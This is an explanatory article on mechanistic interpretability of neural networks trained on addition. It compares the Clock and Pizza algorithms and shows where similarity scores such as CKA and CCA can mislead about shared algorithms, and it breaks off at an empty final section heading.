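# Similar hidden-state geometry in neural networks trained on addition: what it does and does not show about shared algorithms

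## What is being compared when two addition networks are called alike?

Researchers who want to know how neural networks work inside often train small ones on addition. The answers are easy to check, the networks are small enough to analyze in detail, and there is more than one correct way to add, so researchers can ask which way a given network has learned. When they train two such networks separately and compare the hidden states, they often find similar shapes. For instance, the numbers 0 to 58 may lie on a circle in both. This may be because both networks compute the sum by the same method. But both also learned from the same sums, and they may have started from the same random weights or have the same kind of output layer. Any of these could produce similar shapes even if the networks use different methods.

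### A small network that adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a network that makes a good running example. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with a single layer. It performs modular addition with p = 113, which means that sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. Each number has its own token, encoded as a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. This encoding doesn't place 5 next to 6 or make 10 larger than 9, so any such order has to come from training.

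The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then moves information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, producing a new list of 128 numbers there that depends on both. In the next layer, each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of those 128 numbers and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Another set of weights turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers. Each of these lists is a hidden state, which is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and position while it processes an input.

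The last layer contains 113 more lists of 128 numbers, called output directions, one for each possible answer. To compute the logit, or score, of an answer c, the network multiplies the final hidden state entry by entry with the direction for c and adds up the products. It then outputs the answer with the highest logit. The more closely a hidden state points along the direction for 7, the higher the logit of 7.

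The network's adjustable numbers, from the embeddings to the output directions, start at random values called the initial weights. A seed, an integer given to the random number generator, usually determines these values. It can also determine the order of the training examples, as in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), where two runs on addition modulo 97 with the same seed share both their initial weights and their example order. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. Their network got the training sums right after about 1,400 passes through the data but took about 10,000 to get the unseen sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

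Running a network on many pairs (a, b) and collecting the hidden states at one layer gives a cloud of points in 128 dimensions. The pattern of distances and angles among these points is the network's hidden-state geometry. There is no reason to expect the 17th entry in one network to represent the same thing as the 17th entry in another, so matching entries one by one makes little sense. Researchers compare the patterns instead, often using a similarity score that measures how alike two clouds are on the same inputs.

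### Wrapping around and carrying

In ordinary multi-digit addition, unlike modular addition, each digit is a token, and the hard part is the carries. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, splits the school method into four steps: add the digits in each column, determine which sums reach 10, determine where a carried one has to go, and add it. He trained two-layer transformers on three-digit sums, starting from six different sets of initial weights. In the run whose hidden states he plots, the first layer groups the inputs by whether a column's digits sum to 10 or more, with 9 as a special case. The attention in the second layer regroups them by whether a column receives a carried one, and the final block of neurons regroups them again by answer digit. When Kruthoff switched off that final block, accuracy on the hundreds digit fell to 12%, on average over the six runs,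 for sums where a carry runs through a column whose digits sum to 9. Adding one to the output corrected the other 88%, so the block had been adding the carried one.

A column whose digits sum to 9 carries only if the column to its right does. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives the example 555 + 448 = 1003, where the leading 1 depends on the units column. A network that writes its answer from left to right has to work out all of these carries before it produces the first digit. Modular addition has no such chain of carries, so a finding about one task is little evidence about the other until someone has checked that it holds there too.

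### Numbers on a circle

Networks trained on modular addition often arrange their embeddings in circles. A circle of frequency f puts the number a at the point

(cos 2πfa/p, sin 2πfa/p).

With p = 12 and f = 1 this is a clock face, apart from the direction of travel. Each step is 30 degrees, 0 sits at (1, 0), 3 at (0, 1) and 6 at (−1, 0). Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use the sum 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The angles are 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420, or 60 after a full turn, and 60 degrees is where 2 sits. A network holds coordinates rather than angles, but two school identities do the same work:

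cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The inputs (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6 give (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2. If the output direction for each answer c is also c's position on the circle, the logit of c is cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p). When f and p have no common factor, this equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for all others.

The frequency f is the number of times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. With p = 12 and f = 5, each number sits 150 degrees past the one before it, so the order round the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. Addition works just as well as with f = 1, although each number has different neighbours.

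One circle is enough in principle, but the right answer then scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues work through the case p = 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total is about 0.01, against 2 for the right answer. An answer wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these frequencies, so a third is needed to lower its total. Their main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed to very probably give a clear margin grows only as the logarithm of p. The counts in their trained networks followed a logarithmic curve. A typical hidden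 state therefore contains several circles in different planes of the same space, and a plot of two well-chosen dimensions shows one of them.

### Five claims

"These two networks are alike" can mean at least five things, listed here by how much they say about the computation.

1. Same outputs: both networks give the same answer to every input.
2. Same recoverable information: a decoder can read the same facts from the hidden states of both.
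3. Same geometry: the hidden states of both show the same pattern of distances and angles.
4. Same intermediate quantities in causal use: both form, say, the same carries on the way to the answer, and changing a carry changes the answer to match.
5. Same algorithm at a stated level: at some specified degree of detail, both go from input to answer through the same sequence of quantities and operations.

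Two networks can agree on every output and still differ in what their hidden states contain. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained two simple designs on sums modulo 59. One adds the embeddings of a and b, and the other concatenates them. In the adding design, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 produce identical hidden states from that point on, so no decoder can recover which number came first. In the concatenating design, the first layer keeps separate circles for a and b, so the order can be recovered. Networks that give the same answers on a limited set of sums can differ even more. After 1,400 training passes, the network of Nanda and colleagues had memorised its training sums and answered them correctly without using the five frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability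 research, describes an account of grokking in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete inside one network. Testing on unseen sums reveals memorisation, but it cannot distinguish between two designs that both add correctly.

The same information can be recoverable from hidden states with different geometries. A decoder can identify any of the twelve numbers without error on both clock faces above, although 0 and 1 are 30 degrees apart when f = 1 and 150 degrees apart when f = 5. Quirke and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Their adders classify each column of digits by whether it carries, does not carry, or depends on the column to the right. Plots of the relevant hidden states always separated these three classes, but the arrangement of the clusters varied from network to network. These networks shared an algorithm by the tests that Quirke and colleagues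 ran, so a difference in geometry does not rule out a shared method.

A plot or a decoder can find structure that later layers hardly use. Zhong and colleagues examined a network with six circles in its embedding. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy. The other three were just as visible but contributed little to the network's predictions. On their own they reached 16.7% accuracy, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles helped early in training and then fell out of use. The mismatch is smaller in Nanda and colleagues' main network, where the embedding has six frequencies and later layers make significant use of only five.

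Decoders also can't show whether a network uses the information they read. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), small classifiers read the carries of three-digit sums from a large language model's hidden states with almost no errors by layer 19, so the carries are available there. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it. Establishing use requires changing the hidden state. Kruthoff did this crudely by switching off a block. Quirke and colleagues did it more finely with interchange interventions, which replace part of a hidden state with the same part from a run on another input. Swapping only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it.

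Two networks can compute their answers from the same quantities and still use different methods. The school method adds 555 + 448 from the right. The units column makes 13, the carried one turns the 9 in the tens column into 10, and the process continues leftwards. The method that Quirke and colleagues extracted from their networks starts on the left. It marks the hundreds column as uncertain, because 5 + 4 is 9, marks the tens column the same way, and resolves both when it finds that the units column carries. Both methods use the same column digits and carries, and flipping a carry would corrupt the same answer digit in each. An experiment that tested only those quantities would find no difference, although the methods work in different orders and the school method has no "uncertain" value. For modular addition, Zhong and colleagues claim that networks with circular representations can also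 use two different procedures, which they call Clock and Pizza, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute this.

The last claim includes the words "at a stated level" because the verdict can change with the level. McCracken and colleagues use the example of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points. One programmer may build it on a linked list and another on a queue, and the compiled code will differ considerably, but both have written breadth-first search. Quirke and colleagues searched 27 accurate adders, some of which also subtract, and found every required sub-task in a workable order in all of them. The attention head that did a given job varied between networks, and some networks also computed a carry signal that the method does not need. So the 27 networks share an algorithm at the level of sub-tasks but differ at the level of parts. The evidence is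 uneven because the detailed causal experiments covered only four networks, and the rest were examined only by an automated search with simpler knock-out tests.

### The universality hypothesis

Taking a network apart is slow, and Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis of one layer and one task took significant manual effort. How useful such work is depends largely on the universality hypothesis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines this as the hypothesis that different models learn similar features and circuits (sets of parts that together carry out one job) when trained on similar tasks. If the hypothesis holds, an explanation of one network carries over to others. Otherwise, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see little hope of finding patterns common to networks with different initial weights, architectures and training data, and each new network would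 need its own analysis.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and related operations and called their evidence mixed. They could describe the whole family of circuits that the networks drew on, but which of these circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. An explanation would therefore carry over from one network to another only if it described the family rather than particular frequencies. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their method transfers to frontier language models. They point to an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, which found a mixture of lookup tables and rough estimates of magnitude.

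Similar hidden states are among the most common evidence for universality, well beyond arithmetic. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of them across initial weights, network widths, architectures and even training tasks. It also cautions that if the internal structure of trained networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, people who study the networks may really be studying the data. It also cites recent work which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which similarity measure the researcher picks.

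## What do similarity scores measure, and what do they miss?

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures for comparing hidden states. There are so many because researchers disagree about which differences between two networks should count. Representational similarity analysis, centred kernel alignment, canonical correlation and Procrustes alignment are enough to illustrate the disagreement.

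For all four, a researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs and records the hidden states at one layer, one row per input. This gives a table X for the first network and a table Y for the second. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y belong to the same input, but the columns don't correspond. Researchers usually subtract each column's average first, so that both clouds of points are centred on zero.

### Four ways to compare two clouds

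Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions. For n inputs, it measures the distance between each pair of inputs within one network and records the results in an n-by-n table, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a representational dissimilarity matrix. It then does the same for the other network and correlates the two tables, traditionally by rank. This removes the need to match neurons in one system to neurons in the other, as *Representational geometry* points out. RSA is a family of measures, since *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity scores, leaves open both how to compare two inputs and how to compare the two tables.

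Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. It replaces distances with dot products, and its formula for centred tables is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX says how far one neuron of the first network and one of the second rise and fall together over the inputs. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of dot products, which explains its closeness to RSA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) reports that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to it.

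Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

Procrustes alignment rotates and reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. An angular version gives an angle instead.

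The measures differ in which changes to a network's hidden states leave the score untouched:

| Measure | Rotation | Scaling everything by one factor | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | no change | no change | score changes |
| Linear CKA | no change | no change | score changes |
| CCA | no change | no change | no change |
| Procrustes distance | no change | score changes | score changes |
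| Procrustes angle | no change | no change | score changes |

The RSA row depends on the choice of distance. Many neuroscientists use one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, and a rotation can change this distance.

Ignoring rotation makes sense because a circle has the same shape whether it occupies two neurons or is spread across 512. But it also hides differences that affect the computation. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, rotating the neurons' 512 weighted sums would change which sums the neurons set to zero, and so change what the network computes next. The CKA between the original and rotated sums would still be 1. Ignoring overall scale hides less. For example, multiplying the final hidden states by ten widens the gaps between the logits but doesn't change any answers.

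An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so CCA does not measure how large each circle is, and a circle with a radius of 0.001 counts as much as one with a radius of 1. One argument for ignoring size is that the next layer multiplies the hidden state by its weights, so it could undo the stretching without changing the answer. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to such stretching, and that the large directions are the ones that networks with different initial weights share.

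Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure that, like CCA, is unchanged by invertible linear maps cannot tell networks apart when the hidden states have at least as many entries as there are inputs. Addition networks can easily meet this condition. With p = 113 there are only 113 different sums, and Nanda and colleagues' hidden states have 128 entries. If a researcher compares one state per sum, and faint noise spreads the states over all the available dimensions, CCA gives any two networks a perfect score. A common remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA.

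To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, at most 15.1% with SVCCA and at most 10.6% with plain CCA. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well, and one form of CCA slightly beat linear CKA. The test depends on the assumption that corresponding layers ought to look alike, which can fail badly for modular addition.

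### One algorithm, score zero

Suppose a network's hidden state for each sum s consists only of a point on each of m circles of equal strength. The matrix X of hidden states then has p rows, one per sum, and 2m columns, cos(2πfs/p) and sin(2πfs/p) for each of the m frequencies f. A second network has m′ circles and shares k frequencies with the first.

Let p be an odd prime, such as 113. Over all the sums from 0 to p − 1, the squares in each column add up to p/2, and the products of any two different columns add up to 0. So XᵀX has p/2 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives

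‖XᵀX‖ = (p/2)√(2m) and ‖YᵀY‖ = (p/2)√(2m′).

YᵀX has an entry of p/2 wherever a column of Y matches a column of X. Each shared frequency supplies two such matches, its cosine and its sine, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 2k(p/2)². Dividing gives

CKA = 2k / √(2m · 2m′) = k/√(mm′).

For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because f and 113 − f trace the same circle in opposite directions and 0 gives no circle at all. Suppose each network picks 5 of the 56 at random. Each frequency of the first network then has a 5 in 56 chance of occurring in the second, so they share 25/56, or about 0.45, on average. Dividing by 5 gives an expected CKA of about 0.09. The chance that they share none is

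(51/56)(50/55)(49/54)(48/53)(47/52) ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of pairs score exactly 0, another 33% share one frequency and score 0.2, and about 6% score higher. These figures come from the formula, not from measurements of trained networks.

We can learn little about the method from the low scores, because relabelling the numbers turns one frequency into another. Suppose we replace every number s with u·s mod p, for some fixed nonzero u. This preserves addition, since u·a + u·b = u·(a + b). A circle of frequency f puts u·s where a circle of frequency f·u puts s. When p is prime, we can turn any frequency into any other by choosing the right u. With p = 113, for example, u = 59 turns frequency 14 into 35, because 14 × 59 = 826 = 7 × 113 + 35.

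This lets us build two networks that certainly share an algorithm. The first is the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The second is a copy in which each number a has the embedding that 2a had in the original, and each answer c has the output direction that 2c had. When the copy adds 30 and 40, it goes through the same steps as the original does for 60 + 80, which is 27 modulo 113. It then outputs 70, because doubling 70 also gives 27. The copy uses the same operations as the original and is right whenever the original is right on the doubled numbers. But the copy's frequencies are 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, none of which the original has, so the CKA between their circles is 0, however strong each circle is.

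Changing the measure doesn't help. On the idealised circles, all the canonical correlations are also 0, and the two point clouds remain at right angles even after the best rotation. RSA on squared distances, with an ordinary correlation, gives about −0.1. The scores are low because all four measures match points by input. Without labels, the two rings of 113 evenly spaced points look the same, but the inputs are in a different order around each ring.

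A researcher could try every relabelling and keep the best score, which is 1 for the doubled copy. But two networks that learned their frequencies independently are rarely relabelled copies of each other, because a single u changes all five frequencies at once. Some u always matches at least one frequency, so the best score is at least 0.2, but only 56 relabellings have distinct effects on the frequencies, and there are about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Such networks can share the method of placing numbers on circles and adding the angles. They still differ in which wrong answers get logits close to the correct answer's, because that depends on the frequencies.

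Published work partly supports these assumptions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) analyzes a network that reads its input one token at a time, and finds that its last hidden state holds the cosine and sine of a + b at a sparse set of frequencies. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) bears on the random choice of frequencies. It summarizes a theory of two-layer networks in which frequencies compete within each neuron according to their initial sizes and phases. That would make the outcome depend on the initial weights, but it doesn't make all frequencies equally likely or the choices independent.

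The assumption of five frequencies does not hold for some networks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), two-layer networks trained on every input pair have neurons spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. If two such networks had all 56 frequencies at equal strength in their hidden states, the formula would give 56/56 = 1. This perfect score would be weak evidence of a shared algorithm, because 56 equal circles put every sum at the same distance from every other. A network with a separate neuron for each sum would have the same geometry.

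### When the strong circles match

Circles in real networks differ in strength, and CKA weights each by its variance (the square of its radius), which enters the formula twice. Suppose two networks have five circles each but share only one, and the shared circle has three times the radius of the others. Its variance is 9 and each of the others has variance 1, so CKA is 81/(81 + 4), or about 0.95. CCA, which ignores strength, gives 0.2, and the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 9/13, or about 0.69. All three values are derived from the formulas. Reporting only CKA would make the networks look nearly identical, while reporting only CCA would make them look mostly different. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that rescaling or duplicating features can lower raw CKA even between exactly aligned networks.

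A circle can also be strong in the hidden state when later layers barely use it, as with the three nearly idle circles in Zhong and colleagues' network. If two networks like this shared only their idle circles, and all their circles were equally strong, their CKA would be 3/6, even though the circles that contributed most to the outputs had no frequency in common. None of the four formulas includes the weights of the later layers, so the scores don't depend on whether those layers use the shared circles.

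### Which hidden states go into the comparison

A researcher can compare one hidden state per input pair, or first average the states of all pairs with the same sum. Both methods give the same score at a layer where the state depends only on the sum, but the scores can differ completely at earlier layers.

Suppose a middle layer holds a circle for a, a circle for b and a circle for a + b, all equally strong. Two networks use the same frequency for a and b but different ones for the sum. If we compare one state per pair, four of the six dimensions match, so CKA is 4/6, or about 0.67. If we first average the states for each sum, CKA is 0, because a and b each run through all 113 values for a fixed sum and their circles average to zero. If the networks instead shared only the sum's frequency, the scores would be 0.33 and 1. Averaging is better for comparing how two networks represent the sum,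 but it hides whether 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 produce the same state, which is a good test of whether a network has stopped treating them as separate cases.

The score also depends on the token position at which the hidden states are compared. If a transformer processes "a + b =" and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the hidden state at a cannot depend on b, while the state at the equals sign can depend on both. A score computed at a therefore compares how two networks represent a single number, even if the researcher feeds in complete sums. The researcher must also choose which layers to compare, and layers in networks of different depth may have no obvious counterparts. Trying all pairs of layers and reporting the best match makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

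Similarity scores also depend on which inputs are used. The exact zeros above require all 113 sums, because waves of different frequencies may be correlated on a subset. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformer language models with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. The CKA between them was much higher on sentences expressing one kind of fact, such as a person's occupation, than on general text. Before computing CKA, they rescaled each network's hidden states so that all directions had equal variance on general text, because a single dominant direction in the transformers would otherwise have skewed the score.

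### What a high or low score allows one to conclude

A high score supports the third of the five claims, same geometry, for the chosen layer and inputs, apart from any differences the measure ignores. It can also support part of the second claim, same recoverable information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised hidden states limits how much linear decoders fitted to the two networks can differ on average. The decoders can still differ greatly on an important quantity, such as a carry, when the average difference is small, and a network may not use a quantity that can be decoded from it. Even the claim about geometry needs a baseline, because unrelated networks may also score well on such symmetrical inputs.

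High scores between A and B and between B and C also don't guarantee a high score between A and C. If A has a circle of frequency 14, C has one of frequency 35 and B has both, the formula gives 0.71 for A and B, 0.71 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. This matters when sorting many networks into families. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, recommend converting such scores into proper distances first. In this example, the scores convert to angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which meet the requirement that no distance be greater than the sum of the other two.

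A low score means the geometry differs under the chosen measure. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks that behave differently must have dissimilar hidden states somewhere, unless the difference comes from their last layers. They also note that networks that behave alike may have dissimilar hidden states. A low score therefore can't establish that two networks use different algorithms, as the doubled copy shows.

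Both kinds of mismatch occur in trained networks, though the clearest cases come from outside arithmetic. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of several tasks. One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. But when the researchers mapped the states at which each network settles and the routes between them, all the architectures looked very similar, with eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered values. This is good but incomplete evidence of a shared method, because the mapping left out the few networks (under 10%) with an unusual number of such states, and it describes how the networks move between memories without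 intervening on them.

In another task, the networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. Some untrained networks, which couldn't do the task at all, scored as more similar to trained networks than two trained networks with different activation functions did to each other.

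## Do networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or several?

Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both found circles in the embeddings of their networks, but they described two different ways of getting from the circles to the sum, known as the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers, while the Pizza finds the point halfway between them and computes the sum from that midpoint. If both accounts are right, two networks can start from the same circle and run different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, two overlapping groups, argue instead that all these networks run one algorithm.

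### From two points to a sum

Let k be 2πf/p, the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle of frequency f. In both accounts, a starts at (cos ka, sin ka) and b at (cos kb, sin kb).

The Clock adds the angles, as in the earlier example of 8 + 6 on a clock face. It multiplies coordinates to get the position of the sum, (cos k(a + b), sin k(a + b)), and gives each answer c the logit

cos(k(a + b − c)),

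which is highest when c is the sum. An ordinary attention layer can supply the multiplication, because it scales the numbers it passes on by weights that themselves depend on the tokens.

The Pizza starts with an addition instead. The midpoint between the two points is

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second bracket is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and a negative value puts the midpoint on the opposite side. The next layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which turns half the angle of the sum into the whole angle and also removes the effect of the sign. The logit is then

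|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b.

For 8 + 6 on the clock face (p = 12, f = 1), the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60 after a full turn, which is the angle of 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, with 1 + 1 at one end, 7 + 7 at the other and 8 + 6 in between. The lines for different sums pass through the centre at different angles.

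The sum 10 + 4 is also 2 modulo 12, but 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The factor is cos 90° = 0, so all twelve answers get the same logit. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, although their sum is 0, so no later layer could recover the answer from this midpoint. The sums 8 + 6 and 10 + 4 are equally easy for the Clock.

Other frequencies can fix this when p is odd, because no two numbers are then exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another. Zhong and colleagues studied a Pizza network that worked modulo 59 with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. On the clock face, adding frequencies isn't quite enough. Odd frequencies leave 10 and 4 opposite each other, and even frequencies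 put the answers 2 and 8 in the same place, so those two answers tie.

A circle of twice the frequency can break the tie if the network uses it differently from the first. Its midpoint is cos(k(a − b)) · (cos k(a + b), sin k(a + b)), which already has the full angle of the sum, so the network doesn't have to double the angle. The factor cos(k(a − b)) is −1 for opposite numbers, so the network has to subtract this midpoint. This adds −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)) to the logit, which is strongest where the first circle fails. If the second circle has half the weight of the first, the combined factor on cos(k(a + b − c)) is 0.62 for 8 + 6 and 0.5 for 10 + 4. It stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for all pairs, so the repaired Pizza gives nearly the same logits as a Clock.

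The three nearly idle circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network are companions of this kind, one for each main circle. Zhong and colleagues suspect that companions help early in training. Consistent with this, removing one from a similar network after only 600 passes through the training data lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs can't multiply two numbers, but two such neurons can produce an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so differences of absolute values can roughly double an angle. For 8 + 6, the midpoint's coordinates are x = −0.75 and y = −0.43. The first coordinate of the new point is |x| − |y| = 0.32, and the second is (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.61. The new point is at 63 degrees, which is close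 enough to 60 degrees, the angle for 2, to select 2 as the answer.

Trained networks use many more neurons for this. In one simple network, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons serving a single circle and confirmed, by observing their outputs for different inputs, that together they approximate a wave with twice the midpoint's angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains why the weights have this effect.

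They found that each neuron mainly uses one frequency and has a preferred direction θ on that frequency's circle. Its output is greatest when the midpoint lies in that direction and falls to zero when the midpoint is 90 degrees away. The neuron adds most to the logits of answers near the angle 2θ. For 8 + 6, the neuron that prefers 210 degrees responds most strongly and supports the answer at 420 degrees, which is the same angle as 60. Neurons that prefer 180 and 240 degrees respond less and support answers at 0 and 120 degrees, on either side of the right one. When the preferred directions cover the circle evenly, the contributions to either side of the right answer cancel.

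With very many neurons, the sum becomes an integral. Writing s for k(a + b)/2 and φ for the neuron's phase (the negative of its preferred direction), Yip and colleagues show that

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs over a full turn. A real layer has a few hundred neurons, so it approximates the integral as one would approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. The factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| is the same for all neurons of a frequency and stays outside the integral.

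In Yip and colleagues' main network, which had 512 neurons and four frequencies, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also derived an upper bound on this error from the weights alone, without running every input. The bound is 48 to 70%, much looser than the measured error, but it shows that the explanation constrains the layer's behaviour on inputs nobody has checked.

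The account fits most of the 151 networks they trained with different seeds, but not all. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output phase was close to twice the input phase at every frequency. Across the 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency.

### Telling the two apart in trained networks

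Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and in the other they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so the attention layer could add but not multiply. They used two measures to classify the networks.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the embedding of a affect a logit in the same way as small changes to the embedding of b. It is the cosine between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over a sample of inputs and answers. A Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its value is 1. For an ideal Clock, the cosine is cos(k(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. The network with constant attention scored 0.99. The one with ordinary attention scored 0.33, so it is far from a Pizza but isn't an ideal Clock either.

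Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0, because the difference determines the logit completely. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the other network scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues take values up to 0.4 as typical of Pizzas and higher values as typical of Clocks. But an ideal Clock gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, so both spreads are zero and the ratio is undefined. A high value in a trained network describes whatever variation remains in the logit, which needn't have anything to do with the Clock.

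They also erased all but one circle from the embeddings. With constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for pairs of numbers with certain differences, as the Pizza account predicts. With ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This gap is weaker evidence than the failures on particular pairs, because the formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza network.

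To see what determines whether a network learns Pizza or Clock, Zhong and colleagues trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measures moved from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, which they attribute to extra width strengthening the ordinary layers more than the attention. But ordinary attention does not guarantee a Clock. After several attempts, they obtained a network of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention that scored as a clear Pizza on both measures.

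These results apply to a minority of the trained networks, since only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12% of the deeper ones passed the test for circular embeddings. The others showed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues attribute such curves to plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other, when each wave has a partner of the same frequency elsewhere in the embedding. This explains the curves, but it isn't clear that it also explains why the other networks failed the test, because the test scored each dimension separately.

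Classifying a network by its logits may also give the wrong label. Yip and colleagues used constant attention in all their networks, so these should be Pizzas. Yet the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%. When they counted only the contribution of the absolute values, which double the angle, the Clock formula explained 85% and the Pizza formula 99%. The rest of the logits came from a weaker second frequency in each neuron. For about 84% of neurons across the 151 networks, this second frequency was twice the main one, and it corrected the logits as the companion circle does on the clock face.

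This seems to conflict with the finding that companion circles ended up nearly idle. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues used much stronger weight decay than Yip and colleagues (2, compared with 0.01). Weight decay pulls weights towards zero and tends to remove those that contribute little. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Similarity scores for an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza

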